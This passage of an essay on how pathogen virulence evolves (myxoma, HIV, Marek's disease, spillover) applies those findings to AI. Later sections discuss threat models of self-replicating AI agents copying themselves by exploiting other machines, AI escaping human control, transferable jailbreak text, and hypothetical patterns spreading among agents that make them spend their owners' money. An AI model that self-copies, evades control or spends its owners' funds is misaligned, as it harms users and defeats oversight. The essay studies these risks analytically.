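If harm doesn't increase transmission, the mildest strain wins, as the older theory predicted. With the square root, each increase in harm adds less to transmission than the last, and the middle strain wins. If transmission rises in proportion to harm, the deadliest strain wins, and a still deadlier one would beat it. The hypothesis therefore predicts an intermediate level of harm only if the curve flattens. Most models assume that it does, but *The virulence–transmission relationship in an obligate killer* (2017) points out that few experiments have tested this assumption.

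A second trade-off is that hosts may clear a mild strain quickly because there is less of it to clear, so the recovery rate γ may fall as virulence α rises. A pathogen that is too mild may then spread less, even if it loses a lot of transmission when its host dies.

### Myxoma virus in rabbits

Myxoma is the textbook example of a virus becoming milder. It seems to do little harm to its original hosts in the Americas, but it is lethal to European rabbits, which settlers had brought to Australia. In 1950 scientists released a strain there that killed 99.8% of the rabbits it infected. Within a few months it had killed tens of millions, perhaps hundreds of millions.

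Over the following decades, Frank Fenner and other researchers collected virus from wild rabbits and tested it on laboratory rabbits of the same species. The laboratory rabbits had not evolved any resistance, so if a later sample killed fewer of them, the virus must have changed.

Within two years, slightly milder strains of the myxoma virus were the most common, although people were still releasing the deadlier ones, according to *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents* (2012). These milder strains still killed 90–99% of infected rabbits. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* (Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues, 2022) reports that most samples from 1951 to 1980 killed between 60% and 95%.

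The reason seems to be how the virus spreads. Mosquitoes and fleas pick it up on their mouthparts when they bite through infected skin. The original strain killed rabbits in 10 to 12 days, which left little time for bites, whereas rabbits with the most common later strains survived for 17 to 28 days on average. But a rabbit that controls the infection early has less virus in its skin for insects to pick up. In laboratory rabbits, the strains that spread best killed 50–70% of those infected. Strains in the wild were somewhat deadlier, and Kerr and colleagues suggest this was because wild rabbits had begun to evolve resistance.

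The virus kept evolving, and by the 1990s some strains killed laboratory rabbits faster than the 1950 strain had. Unlike the 1950 strain, they caused the immune system to collapse, and bacteria then spread through the rabbit's organs. Kerr and colleagues tested five more viruses from 2012 and 2013 on susceptible rabbits. Three killed every rabbit within 13 days, and a fourth was nearly as lethal. The fifth was much milder, and most of the rabbits that caught it were still eating and drinking when the trial ended on day 19.

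Kerr and colleagues interpret this as an arms race, in which more resistant rabbits favour more aggressive viruses. When their laboratory's supplier changed, the new rabbits turned out to have some natural resistance. A 1993 virus that had killed the old rabbits in about 12 days took more than 16 to kill the new ones. The same virus would thus count as extremely virulent in the old rabbits but only moderately virulent in the new ones. Kerr and colleagues also warn against comparing the virulence of modern viruses too directly with that of the early strains, because the modern viruses kill partly through bacterial infection.

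### Viral load in HIV

Myxoma shows that virulence can fall and rise, but not what the trade-off curve looks like. HIV shows the curve more clearly. After the first months of infection, the amount of virus in a patient's blood settles at a fairly steady level, called the set-point viral load, which can differ a thousandfold between patients. Patients with more virus are more infectious, but without treatment they develop AIDS sooner.

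Fraser, Hollingsworth and colleagues (2007) measured both effects in *Variation in HIV-1 set-point viral load*. They estimated how long the symptom-free stage lasts from records of 123 men in Amsterdam from before effective treatment existed. They estimated transmission by reanalysing data on Zambian couples in which only one partner had the virus at first. The last column below is the product of the two estimates, which is the number of people one patient could be expected to infect during the symptom-free stage if there were always new partners to infect.

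| Virus copies per millilitre | Symptom-free years | Transmissions per year | Expected infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15.6 | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 9.7 | 0.13 | 1.3 |
| 100,000 | 4.9 | 0.28 | 1.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.1 | 0.31 | 0.7 |

Transmission hardly increases once viral load passes 100,000 copies, so the curve flattens as the hypothesis requires. Fraser and colleagues estimate that total transmission over an infection peaks at about 33,000 copies. The typical patient had about 23,000 in the Dutch group and 55,000 in the Zambian one, both close to the peak on a scale that runs from a thousand to a million.

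This could still be a coincidence, and Fraser and colleagues offered evolution only as a hypothesis. They had combined data on survival among Dutch gay men with data on transmission between heterosexual Zambians, and the two groups carried different types of the virus. They also didn't know whether viral load was heritable. If it depended only on the patient's body, selection on the virus couldn't change it. Later studies have estimated that the virus's genes account for roughly 20–30% of the variation in viral load.

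Blanquart, Grabowski and colleagues (2016), in *A transmission-virulence evolutionary trade-off explains attenuation of HIV-1 in Uganda*, avoided the first problem by taking all their main data from one district. They estimated transmission from 817 couples and the time to AIDS from people whose date of infection was approximately known. In this population the best viral load for the virus was only about 2,500 copies, well below the average, so they predicted that HIV there would become milder. It did become milder, with the typical viral load falling from about 30,000 copies in people infected in the late 1990s to fewer than 10,000 in those infected between 2005 and 2009. Treatment probably contributed little to this drop, since it arrived only in 2004 and patients started it late. However, the 2005–2009 group included only 54 people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

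This is some of the best evidence for the trade-off, because the prediction came from measurements of transmission and survival rather than from the trend itself. But the optimum is about thirteen times lower than the one Fraser and colleagues found, so it is evidently much easier to show that an optimum exists than to locate it. In North America and Europe, viral loads instead rose over about 28 years, by a factor of two to four if the estimated rates held throughout. The same trade-off could explain both trends if the virus started above its optimum where loads fell and below it where they rose, though nobody has shown that this happened.

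More harmful variants can also persist without any obvious advantage. After researchers in the Netherlands discovered an unusually virulent variant of HIV, Franceschi, Drake and colleagues (2025) searched 40,888 viral sequences from the UK for others and found three (*Evidence for circulation of high-virulence HIV-1 subtype B variants*). Without treatment, people with these variants would reach a clinically important level of immune damage in about two years, compared with three and a half for the reference group, although the estimates are imprecise. The variants had been circulating for decades without growing unusually fast or becoming dominant.

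### How general is the trade-off?

Rabbits and HIV might be special cases, so Acevedo, Dillemuth and colleagues (2019), in *Virulence-driven trade-offs in disease transmission*, looked for the pattern across all animal diseases. Of the 6,122 studies they went through, only 29 had usable data on at least one of the four relationships the hypothesis depends on. They reanalysed each study's raw data in the same way, testing whether each relationship rose and whether it flattened out.

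Two of the relationships were clearly positive. Pathogens that multiplied more did more harm and also spread more. An increase of one standard deviation in replication went with increases of about 0.6 standard deviations in virulence and 0.9 in spread. This supports the basic mechanism, in which replication drives both harm and spread.

The most important relationship is between virulence and transmission itself, and Acevedo and colleagues found no clear trend there. Across nine studies, the average slope was −0.02 with a standard error of 0.29, so the data are compatible with a moderate rise, a moderate fall or no change. They also found no significant flattening in any of the curves they could test. Only one study on recovery met their criteria, the original 1982 paper by Anderson and May.

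Nine small studies can't refute the hypothesis. Transmission is hard to measure, and several studies used substitutes such as the number of parasites in the blood. But the results mean that, more than thirty years after Anderson and May proposed the theory, its prediction of intermediate harm rests on a few well-studied diseases and a plausible argument.

Other studies have found exceptions. Leggett, Cornwallis and colleagues (2017), in *Growth rate, transmission mode and virulence in human pathogens*, compared 61 human pathogens and found that the slower-growing ones were more virulent, the opposite of what they had expected. This is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because the theory is mainly about strains of the same pathogen, and different species differ in many other ways. Wargo, Kurath and colleagues (2021), in *Virus shedding kinetics and unconventional virulence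 tradeoffs*, compared strains of one virus, measuring how many rainbow trout each strain killed and how much virus the fish shed. Their results did not fit the classical theory either.

### When spread depends on the host's survival

In the formula, transmission ends when the host dies. How accurate this is depends on how the pathogen travels, which experimenters can change.

A pathogen with vertical transmission passes from parent to offspring, so it does well only if its host lives and reproduces. One with horizontal transmission moves between unrelated hosts, so it depends less on any one host's survival and reproduction. Cressler and colleagues review several experiments in which researchers changed the balance between the two routes. Parasites generally became milder with more vertical transmission and more harmful with more horizontal transmission.

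The bacteriophage λ, a virus that infects bacteria, can spread in two ways. It can make new copies of itself and burst the cell, or insert its genes into the bacterium's chromosome and get copied whenever the cell divides. In one experiment, researchers grew a strain that mostly burst cells in competition with one that mostly stayed dormant. The destructive strain was ahead at first, while many bacteria were uninfected. Once most of the bacteria were infected, the milder strain overtook it. The researchers had predicted this sequence beforehand with a mathematical model.

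*Evolution of virulence in emerging epidemics* (2024) explains why selection favours fast transmission early in an epidemic, when susceptible hosts are common. Harm rises with transmission if the two are linked. Later, few susceptible hosts remain, so a pathogen benefits more from keeping its current host alive. A virus may therefore become milder simply because new hosts are scarce, and a fresh supply of them could reverse the trend.

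Other phage experiments show that geography has a similar effect. If the phages can reach only nearby bacteria, a destructive strain soon runs out of hosts, while a milder one still has some around it. Free movement between distant groups removes this disadvantage. Not all results agree, though. In a different phage, M13, the phages that evolved under horizontal transmission did not significantly slow the growth of the original bacteria, according to *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli* (2016).

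A pathogen that can survive in the environment for years loses little when it kills its host. Biologists call one version of this idea the "curse of the pharaoh", after Lord Carnarvon, who died after entering Tutankhamun's tomb. In one comparison of 16 human respiratory infections, those that survive longest outside the body, such as smallpox and tuberculosis, also kill the largest share of patients. But a comparison of 16 phages found the reverse, and in mathematical models the effect appears only under certain conditions. *The roles of environmental variation and parasite survival in virulence–transmission relationships* (2021) lists 22 studies of parasites that spread through the environment and finds no common pattern.

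Ewald made a similar argument about diseases spread by insects. A patient who is too ill to get out of bed can't easily pass on a cold, but mosquitoes can still carry malaria from that patient to others. The argument fits some human diseases, but later models showed that it does not hold in general.

In *Dissecting transmission to understand parasite evolution*, Silva, King and Koella think part of the trouble is that biologists treat transmission as one thing. A parasite has to multiply in its first host, survive the journey and establish itself in the next host, and it may be good at one stage and bad at another. For example, lines of one mosquito parasite that grow faster inside the host survive less well outside it. In such a case, the disadvantage of exploiting a host heavily comes after the parasite has left.

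### Marek's disease and vaccinated chickens

If the death of hosts limits how harmful a pathogen becomes, preventing death without preventing infection could allow the pathogen to become more harmful. Marek's disease, a viral disease of poultry, has become much deadlier since the mid-twentieth century. The vaccines farmers use against it keep chickens alive, but vaccinated birds can still catch and spread the virus.

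Suppose that, in the square-root example, where the best level of virulence was 1, a vaccine prevents three-quarters of the extra deaths. The bottom of the fraction becomes 1 + α/4. Strains with α = 1, 4 and 16 now score 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8, so the best level has risen to 4. Vaccinated hosts who catch the new strain die from the infection at the rate that unvaccinated hosts did before, while unvaccinated hosts who catch it die at four times that rate.

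Read, Baigent and colleagues (2015), in *Imperfect Vaccination Can Enhance the Transmission of Highly Virulent Pathogens*, tested the idea on chickens. Vaccinating the birds or their mothers helped the birds survive longer, but it also increased the fitness of the more virulent strains and allowed extremely virulent ones to spread. Without vaccination, such strains would tend to kill their hosts and die out.

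The experiment shows that vaccination can keep very deadly strains in circulation. It is harder to establish whether vaccination caused the historical rise in virulence. More virulent strains repeatedly appeared soon after new vaccines, which suggests a link, but *Livestock disease resilience* (2021) notes that no transmission study has directly shown vaccines driving the virus to become more virulent. It also describes an experiment in which unvaccinated chickens were less likely to fall ill if they caught the virus from a vaccinated bird than from an unvaccinated one. Bull and Antia (2022), in *Which 'imperfect vaccines' encourage the evolution of higher virulence?*, add that the original theory assumed a particular form of trade-off and left out some ways a virus could evolve.

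An experiment on malaria in mice gives more direct evidence of evolution. Researchers passed the parasites through 18 mice in succession, using immunised mice for some lines and ordinary mice for others. The parasites became more harmful in both sets of lines, but significantly more so in those passed through immunised mice. *The Need for Evolutionarily Rational Disease Interventions* (2015) explains that a vaccine which completely stops infection or transmission gives the pathogen no opportunity to adapt to vaccinated hosts, so none of this is an argument against vaccines in general.

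### Rivals, short lives and accidental harm

The level of harm that selection favours also depends on whether a pathogen shares its host with other strains. If two unrelated strains infect the same animal, a strain gains little by doing less harm, since the other will use up the host anyway. In mixed infections of rodent malaria, the most virulent strain came to dominate and transmitted best. Selection favours lower harm more when the strains are close relatives, because a strain that does less damage to the host then helps copies of its own genes.

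Selection also favours more harm when hosts are likely to die soon of something else, because a parasite then gains little by sparing them. In the square-root example, the best α always equals μ + γ, the rate at which infections end for other reasons, so doubling that rate doubles the best level of virulence. In several experiments, parasites became more virulent when researchers shortened their hosts' lives. But in another, replacing 80% of the hosts at a time made the parasites milder, probably because it left fewer strains competing inside each host.

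The harm described so far results from something that helps a pathogen spread, but harm can also be a by-product of a trait that selection favours for another reason. This is especially likely in microbes that can live outside a host. In one case Cressler and colleagues mention, bacteria became less harmful to hosts because they had adapted to escape predators in their environment. In another, starvation outside the host made a microbe more harmful.

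Su, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Host and antibiotic jointly select for greater virulence in Staphylococcus aureus*, studied a bacterium that commonly lives on human skin and in the nose but can cause fatal infections if it enters the blood. They used two strains, one resistant to a group of antibiotics and one sensitive to them. They let six populations of each strain evolve under each of four conditions, with or without a nematode worm as host and with or without an antibiotic dose too low to stop the bacteria growing, for a total of 48 populations.

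After twelve rounds, the populations that had faced both the worms and the antibiotic were the deadliest to worms. In the sensitive strain, these populations had accumulated mutations in a gene that helps control the formation of biofilms, the slimy layers in which bacteria shelter. Biofilms are linked to both antibiotic resistance and virulence, so a mutation that protects the bacteria from the drug may also make them more virulent. The revised version of May 2026 still gives this as only a probable explanation. The experimenters were also deliberately selecting for virulence, so the antibiotic can explain only why virulence rose further in some populations than in others.

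The basic formula cannot predict harm that arises as a correlated trait, because it assumes that virulence changes through its own effects on transmission and the length of infection. A correlated trait can increase as long as the trait it is tied to is useful enough.

### Do viruses become less lethal?

In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), Boudry suggests that biology offers some reassurance about AI systems that evolve in the wild. One of Boudry's examples is that viruses "often evolve to become less lethal over time".

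The claim that viruses often become less virulent over time is hard to check, because nobody has followed a representative sample of viruses from their first appearance. It fits myxoma in the 1950s and HIV in Uganda, but not myxoma in the 1990s, HIV in Europe and North America, or Marek's disease. Acevedo and colleagues say that evidence for such a decline is scarce and that the old theory has fallen out of favour for lack of support.

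The "milder" myxoma strains still killed most of the laboratory rabbits they infected. Wild rabbits did better partly because they had evolved resistance, after an enormous number of them had died. Falling death rates may therefore reflect changes in the hosts rather than in the virus. A long history with one host also does not guarantee that a virus will be safe for another. Myxoma gained the ability to infect Iberian hares in 2018 and is still causing a dramatic decline in their numbers, according to *Enrichment and Reduction of Microsatellite Regions in the Myxoma Virus Genome* (2026).

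Boudry's remark would be more accurate if it said that viruses tend to become less lethal when they lose more transmission than they gain by killing the host. This is much less reassuring, because whether that condition holds has to be established separately for each virus.

### What to ask about AI

The same facts have to be established for AI, because the trade-off hypothesis makes assumptions that may or may not hold for a chatbot, a persona or a set of model weights. Three questions cover these assumptions.

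Virulence can limit a pathogen's spread because infections end sooner when hosts die. Harm would similarly shorten an AI system's time in use if harmed users left, or if a company or platform withdrew the system because of the harm. A study could test this by comparing how long people keep using more and less harmful systems, but it would have to account for harm that users notice only later or never.

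Harm's effect on an AI system's spread depends on whether the harmed party controls that spread. When myxoma kills a rabbit, mosquitoes can no longer pick up the virus from it, so the virus loses chances to spread. With AI, one person may suffer the harm while another pays for the system and a third decides whether to copy it. The effect may also differ by route of spread, as Douglas argued for personas.

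In pathogens, spread and harm are linked because replication makes a host both more infectious and more ill. An AI system might instead win users by being cheaper or more accurate, and then there would be no reason to expect a trade-off. To find one, researchers would need to identify a trait that both attracts and harms users, and measure whether its appeal levels off before the harm does.

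## What happens to harm when a pathogen changes host

The trade-off hypothesis is about pathogens that have lived in a host species long enough for selection to adjust how much harm they do. When a pathogen passes from its usual host species into a new one, which biologists call spillover, the harm it does can rise or fall enormously. Many of the most frightening human diseases come from pathogens that normally live in other animals. Ebola virus, for example, seems to cause bats little trouble but often kills people.

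Writers who compare AI systems with pathogens also use this idea. Some worry about an AI equivalent of the outbreak in Wuhan, or about patterns of text that spread between AI systems and harm people only as a side effect.

### Harm that selection did not shape

In *The evolution and expression of virulence*, Ebert and Bull (2008) divide the history of a disease into three phases: first contact with a new host, the period just after the pathogen becomes established there, and the long period that follows. They argue that evolutionary theory can't predict how harmful a pathogen will be at first contact, because the genes that cause the harm evolved under other conditions. For example, the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin did not evolve to kill people, and the roundworm *Toxocara canis*, which normally lives in dogs, did not evolve to blind them.

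The new host is often also a dead end. A mutation that made the rabies virus kill people half as fast wouldn't help it spread, because infected people still wouldn't infect anybody. The virus depends on dogs and other animals to spread, so selection changes its effect on people only as a by-product of changing its effect on those animals.

Even so, harm in a new host can be low or high. Alizon (2023), in *Predicting the virulence of future emerging zoonotic viruses*, points out that a virus poorly adapted to people may do very little harm because the immune system clears it quickly, or a great deal because it provokes a dangerously violent immune reaction. Most parasites can't infect a new host at all. According to Ebert and Bull, experiments mostly find that infections are milder in new pairs of host and parasite than in established ones, with occasional severe exceptions. Cowpox was so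 mild in the women who caught it from cows that Edward Jenner used it to protect people against smallpox. But the fox tapeworm, which also infects people accidentally, kills nearly all untreated patients within 15 years.

Selection on harm begins only if the pathogen starts spreading among its new hosts, and even then its direction is hard to predict. *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence* (Visher, Evensen and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons. While few hosts are infected, chance can matter more than selection. The pathogen may also be so badly adapted to its new host that some mutations help it spread without any drawback, whereas a long-established pathogen probably already has such improvements and can spread faster only by doing more harm. The myxoma virus began far above the level of virulence at which it spread best in European rabbits, and it became milder.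 When a bacterium spread through North American house finches, mild strains did best at first, but more harmful ones then replaced them.

### One virus in 48 species of fly

In *The Causes and Consequences of Changes in Virulence following Pathogen Host Shifts*, Longdon, Hadfield and colleagues (2015) gave one virus to 48 species of fly, because diseases that emerge naturally differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. They pricked nearly 3,000 flies with a needle dipped in the virus, which came from the common laboratory fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*. They pricked a similar number with a virus-free solution and counted deaths in both groups for 20 days.

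In some species the virus caused no extra deaths. In two others it killed about 90% of the flies by the fourth day. The death rate in its usual host fell between these extremes, so a change of host could make the virus either more or less harmful.

Closely related fly species tended to die at similar rates, and the flies' family tree explained about 75% of the variation between species (plausible range 48% to 97%). Death rates did not consistently rise or fall with a species' distance from the usual host. How quickly the virus kills a species is therefore easier to predict from its effect on close relatives than from how far it has jumped. Death rates were also higher in species where the virus multiplied more, which suggests that the damage came mainly from the virus itself rather than from an overreaction by the immune system.

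Every fly was injected with the virus, so the experiment measured how harmful an infection is once it happens, but not how often the virus would cross between species in nature.

Longdon and colleagues also tested how the virus spreads. It spread in 11% of the vials when they kept healthy adults with a living infected fly, and in 80% when they put eggs in with the corpse of an infected fly. If the same is true outside the laboratory, killing the host could help this virus, and selection would do little to make it mild in any species.

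Longdon, Day and colleagues (2018) later let the virus evolve in 19 fly species (*Host shifts result in parallel genetic changes when viruses evolve*). Viruses that evolved separately in the same species became genetically more alike than viruses from different species, and closely related hosts also tended to produce the same changes. How closely hosts are related therefore helps predict how a virus will adapt, as well as how much harm it does when it first arrives.

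### Animal viruses in people

Researchers can't run the fly experiment on people, so they look for patterns in past outbreaks. The first chapter of Guth's 2022 dissertation, *The dynamics and evolutionary underpinnings of zoonotic transmission and emergence*, was published as a paper in 2019. It covers 67 viruses that people catch from mammals without insects as carriers. For each virus, the study recorded the case fatality rate (the share of patients who die) and scored its spread among people from 1 (none known) to 4 (permanent circulation).

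Viruses from animals more distantly related to us killed a larger share of patients but spread less well between people. Bat viruses were the deadliest, with fatality rates more than double those of rodent viruses, although bats and rodents are about equally distant from us. Viruses that reached people through an intermediate species also tended to be deadly, even when that species was a close relative of ours. Guth suggests that this may be the most dangerous route, because a deadly virus from a distant host could adapt to a body like ours on the way, but the data did not show that viruses taking this route spread better among people.

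*Disease mortality in domesticated animals is predicted by host evolutionary relationships* found a similar effect of distance. The odds of death double for each additional 10 million years of evolutionary distance between the new host and the parasite's known hosts. If an infection kills 10% of animals in one species, it would kill about 18% in a species 10 million years further from the known hosts.

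The effect of evolutionary distance is less certain than these results suggest. *Bats host the most virulent—but not the most dangerous—zoonotic viruses* (Guth, Mollentze and colleagues, 2022) extended the 2019 analysis to 89 viruses, including bird viruses and insect-borne ones. Distance from primates no longer helped to predict fatality. Birds are more distantly related to us than any mammal is, and their viruses were not unusually deadly. Bat viruses were still the deadliest, with a predicted fatality rate of 65.6%, although the margin of error overlapped with those of other groups. The estimate fell considerably when rabies and its relatives were excluded, but bats still ranked highest.

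Guth and colleagues think harm may rise with distance only up to a point, beyond which a virus can barely grow in the new host. Their measure of distance was also crude, with only six possible values, so they could have missed a real effect.

The case fatality rate is an imperfect measure of virulence. If an infection kills at a rate α and the body clears it at a rate σ, the share of patients who die is α / (α + σ). An infection that kills slowly but that the body never clears, such as untreated HIV, can therefore have a higher fatality rate than one that kills at a higher rate but lasts only a week.

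The viruses with the highest case fatality rates are not the ones that kill the most people. About 71% of the viruses in the 2022 study have never been known to spread between people. Total deaths depended much more on the type of virus and the circumstances of the outbreak than on the animal the virus came from. SARS-CoV-2, the virus behind COVID-19, had a case fatality rate of only 2.2% but had killed 4 million people by July 2021.

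### Why bat viruses might be so deadly

Bats can carry large amounts of some viruses without becoming ill. *Reservoir host immunology and life history shape virulence evolution in zoonotic viruses* (Brook, Rozins and colleagues, 2023) presents a mathematical model of how this tolerance affects a virus's evolution. Flying puts great strain on the body, and bats have evolved ways of limiting inflammation that also protect them during infections. A virus can then multiply quickly, and so spread quickly, without killing the bat. The same growth rate may kill an animal that lacks this protection.

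The arithmetic of the vaccine example can also apply to the bat's tolerance. If tolerance prevents three-quarters of the deaths, the virus does best by growing four times as fast, and a person without that tolerance suffers four times the harm that the bat does. Selection favoured fast growth in a host that could cope with it, but did not favour that level of harm in any host.

The full model reproduced the broad pattern of human fatality rates for pathogens from different groups of mammals. This is encouraging but not decisive, because Brook and colleagues lacked immune measurements for most of the animals and estimated them from traits such as body size and metabolism. They also compared the model with records of known outbreaks, which may leave out many mild infections.

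### The spillovers that nobody notices

Suppose 100 animal viruses infect people, and ten of them are deadly. If doctors identify nine of the ten deadly viruses but only nine of the ninety mild ones, half the known viruses will be deadly. Anyone who relied on the records would think viruses that spill over from animals were five times as likely to be deadly as they are.

Real surveillance has the same weakness. *Challenges in understanding and communicating the risk of zoonotic disease spillover* explains that researchers who start from sick people and work backwards will probably undercount infections caught from animals, because many cause only minor symptoms or go unrecorded, especially where people have little access to healthcare. Wille, Geoghegan and Holmes (2021), in *How accurately can we assess zoonotic risk?*, argue that the data are so incomplete and biased that attempts to identify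 risky animals mostly pick out the ones scientists have studied most.

Guth and colleagues doubt that unrecorded mild infections explain their result for bats, because other poorly studied animals do not appear to carry such deadly viruses. That is a reasonable defence of the comparison between bats and other animals, but not of estimates of the average harm of all spillovers, since mild infections could be missing from every group. Missing mild infections also affect the link between harm and spread. Visher and colleagues note that the deadliest new viruses tend to spread poorly among people, as the trade-off hypothesis predicts, but that the records do not show the predicted disadvantage of being too mild. A virus that gave three people a slight cold and then died out would probably never be recorded.

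### Adapting to one host and losing another

Researchers can use serial passage to watch a pathogen adapt to a new host. They infect an animal, take some of its blood after a few days, inject that into the next animal, and repeat this many times. Ebert (1998), in *Experimental evolution of parasites*, found that the pathogen generally becomes more harmful to the new host and less harmful to the old one.

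Harm rises in the new host because the fastest-growing parasites take over inside each animal, and the researcher then injects them into the next one. Their spread doesn't depend on the animal walking around, meeting others or surviving much beyond the next injection. The parasites become less harmful to the old host because changes that help them grow in one environment often make them worse at growing in another.

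Vaccine makers relied on this second effect long before genetic engineering. They produced live vaccines against measles, mumps, yellow fever and other diseases by growing dangerous pathogens in laboratory cultures until the pathogens no longer grew well in people. But the weakened virus in the oral polio vaccine has occasionally regained its virulence while passing from person to person, and caused local epidemics.

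Serial passage does not always increase harm. *Effects of an alternative host on the prevalence and intensity of infection* describes a bumblebee parasite that became less likely to infect bees after repeated passage, although the infections that did occur were heavier. It also cites a honeybee virus and a cucumber fungus that became milder.

Harm can also fall if hosts are allowed to die before the researcher collects the parasite. *Experimental evolution of Plasmodium yoelii in single and helminth-coinfected mice* reports an experiment of this kind with mouse malaria, in which a mouse's death ended the parasite line it carried. The lines that reached the highest numbers in the blood died out, and in mice that carried only malaria, the surviving lines became less virulent after ten passages.

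### The dispute over a "Wuhan moment"

In their paper on evolvable AI, Müller and colleagues discuss self-replication and uncontrolled evolution, then ask whether we are getting closer to "a kind of Wuhan moment with worldwide repercussions". Boudry thinks the comparison is overblown. The ancestors of the COVID-19 virus underwent selection in bats and other wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, whereas people have always controlled how AI systems reproduce. Even if the virus leaked from a laboratory, it was only a few mutations away from one that was already successful in the wild.

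Boudry originally wrote that selection had made the virus's ancestors virulent, then changed this to infectious and transmissible after a reader pointed out that selection doesn't favour harm for its own sake. A long history in bats can help explain why a virus spreads well, but selection in bats never acted on how much it would harm people. The lack of a wild history is therefore a reason to doubt that AI systems would spread well by themselves, but not a reason to expect them to be harmless if they did.

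Unlike viruses, AI systems may also acquire the ability to spread through training, without evolving it. Engineers train them to write software and operate computers, and some of the unauthorised self-copying that Müller and colleagues cite relied on exploiting weaknesses in other machines.

It is also unclear how much a history of selection for docility would protect us if AI systems escaped human control. One of Boudry's readers observed that feral dogs keep many of the traits people bred into them, so AI systems selected for docility might stay fairly docile. The oral polio vaccine is a less comforting example, because a strain that people had made harmless became dangerous again once it circulated freely. But that strain's ancestors were already well adapted to people, so it only had to regain an old ability, whereas AI systems have no wild ancestors to revert to.

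Müller and colleagues accept in their reply that the virus evolved in the wild and that evolvable AI may be only at an early stage. They say the point of their comparison was that people knew of all the conceivable routes to new animal-borne diseases before the pandemic, and that stricter regulation could have constrained them. Boudry doubts both claims. Many epidemiologists expected the next pandemic to be influenza, and nobody could have listed the mutations that made this coronavirus so successful. Banning markets that sell exotic animals would have been sensible, but it would only have lowered the risk.

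"All conceivable routes" is probably too strong, but regulators can close a market without predicting a particular virus. They can likewise restrict self-copying AI agents without knowing what the first dangerous one will look like. Both sides would ban the release of such agents, so they disagree mostly about how urgent the danger is and how much a ban could prevent.

### Copying that bypasses people

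Douglas points out that nothing selects against harming people when a pattern passes directly between AI systems. *Persona Parasitology* says it is still unclear whether such patterns would become harmful, but cites the animal origins of many of the worst human pandemics as a reason to worry.

This evidence is weak because it starts from the worst pandemics and leaves out the animal infections that did little or no harm. Pandemic viruses also spread from person to person, whereas the AI patterns would spread from one system to another and affect people only as a side effect.

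Rabies is a closer comparison. People don't pass it on, yet it is among the animal-borne viruses that have killed the most people, because dogs live alongside us and infect us repeatedly. Hantaan virus, which people catch from field mice on farmland, has killed more than 18 times as many people as ten other rodent viruses of the same type combined. Guth and colleagues think this is mainly because the rodents that carry the other viruses have less contact with people. An AI agent that handles somebody's email and payments acts for them every day, so even a pattern that rarely did harm could do a lot of harm in total.

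If people play no part in the copying, selection doesn't limit harm to them, but that harm won't necessarily be high. For example, one pattern that spreads among AI agents might make them add a harmless phrase to their messages, while another might make them spend their owners' money on computing time to send more copies. Harm to people wouldn't slow the spread of either pattern. If spending money produces many more copies, the expensive pattern will become common, much as fast-growing viruses do in bats, because the spending doesn't harm the agents themselves. If it produces no more copies than the harmless phrase does, selection won't favour it.

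In practice, people will probably play some part in spreading a pattern. Suppose that 90 of every 100 copies are made through AI systems and 10 through users, and that a more harmful version loses half of the copies made through users, leaving 95. If the same change makes the pattern 6% better at spreading between AI systems, the total rises to just over 100. Selection against harming people is therefore weak when they account for few of the copies. People can also shut down systems that harm them, even if they did nothing to spread the pattern, but only when they notice the harm and can tell where it came from.

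The biological studies would be more useful for prediction if AI had an equivalent of the host's family tree. *Persona Parasitology* gives no measure of how closely related two AI hosts are. It mentions that text designed to defeat one model's safeguards often works on other models. This suggests that models share weaknesses, but not that models with a common ancestor share more of them. Hugging Face's records of which models were built from which could be a starting point. Researchers would still have to test whether related models react similarly to the same pattern, as related flies did to the same virus.

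Such a measure would apply only between models, because a model and a person have no common ancestor. A string of text that changes how a model behaves may do nothing to someone who reads it. But a pattern can harm people without taking hold in them, just as the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin can poison someone through contaminated food without growing inside them.

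## How harmful ideas and practices spread in models of cultural evolution

People have taught one another useless cures for centuries, and have burned their neighbours as witches. Unlike a virus, an idea spreads only if people learn it, and people can refuse to adopt one that hurts them. Researchers in cultural evolution, who study how the things people learn from each other change over time, have found several ways that harmful ideas could spread anyway.

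Models of cultural evolution may fit some AI systems better than models of disease do, because people usually choose the chatbots and prompts they use.

### Whom and what people copy

The geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman published the first mathematical models of cultural evolution in 1973. Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues (2024) recount in *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* that the pair were responding to claims that genes determine intelligence, and wanted to separate what children inherit from what they learn. Children learn from their parents (vertical transmission), people their own age (horizontal transmission), and teachers and other unrelated adults (oblique transmission).

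*Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics* notes that learning from people other than parents can keep harmful traits going. Suppose followers of a practice have 10% fewer children than everyone else. If only parents teach it, 100 followers will leave 90 in the next generation, and the practice will slowly die out. If they also win over 20 children from other families, there will be 110 followers and the practice will spread.

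Beginning in 1978, the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the human ecologist Peter Richerson added psychology to these models by asking how people choose what to learn. One rule is to copy successful people, which is usually sensible, but it can be hard to tell which of their habits made them successful. If the best fisherman in a village also avoids a nutritious food, young people may copy this taboo along with his fishing methods. The taboo then spreads as a correlated trait, even if it leaves them slightly worse fed.

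Another rule is to copy the majority. Suppose that 60% of adults hold a belief, and that each child asks three adults at random and adopts whatever most of them think. About 65% of the children will hold the belief. If only 40% of adults hold it, about 35% of the children will. This happens whether or not the belief is true or useful. Copying the majority can't make a rare practice common, but it can preserve a harmful one that is already common and stop a better alternative from spreading.

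People also find some content easier to remember and more interesting to repeat. In experiments on retelling, they favour negative information over positive, social over non-social, and details that fit a stereotype over those that don't, according to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*. A frightening rumour may therefore spread further than a dull correction.

Boyd and Richerson distinguished these preferences from "guided variation", in which people alter what they have learned before passing it on. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015) explain in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* that guided variation isn't selection. Selection changes how common existing variants are, so it requires more than one variant, whereas guided variation can change a population in which everyone starts with the same one. The model that rewrote the prompts in Pilgrim and colleagues'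 simulated market may have had a similar effect.

### Remedies that spread because they fail

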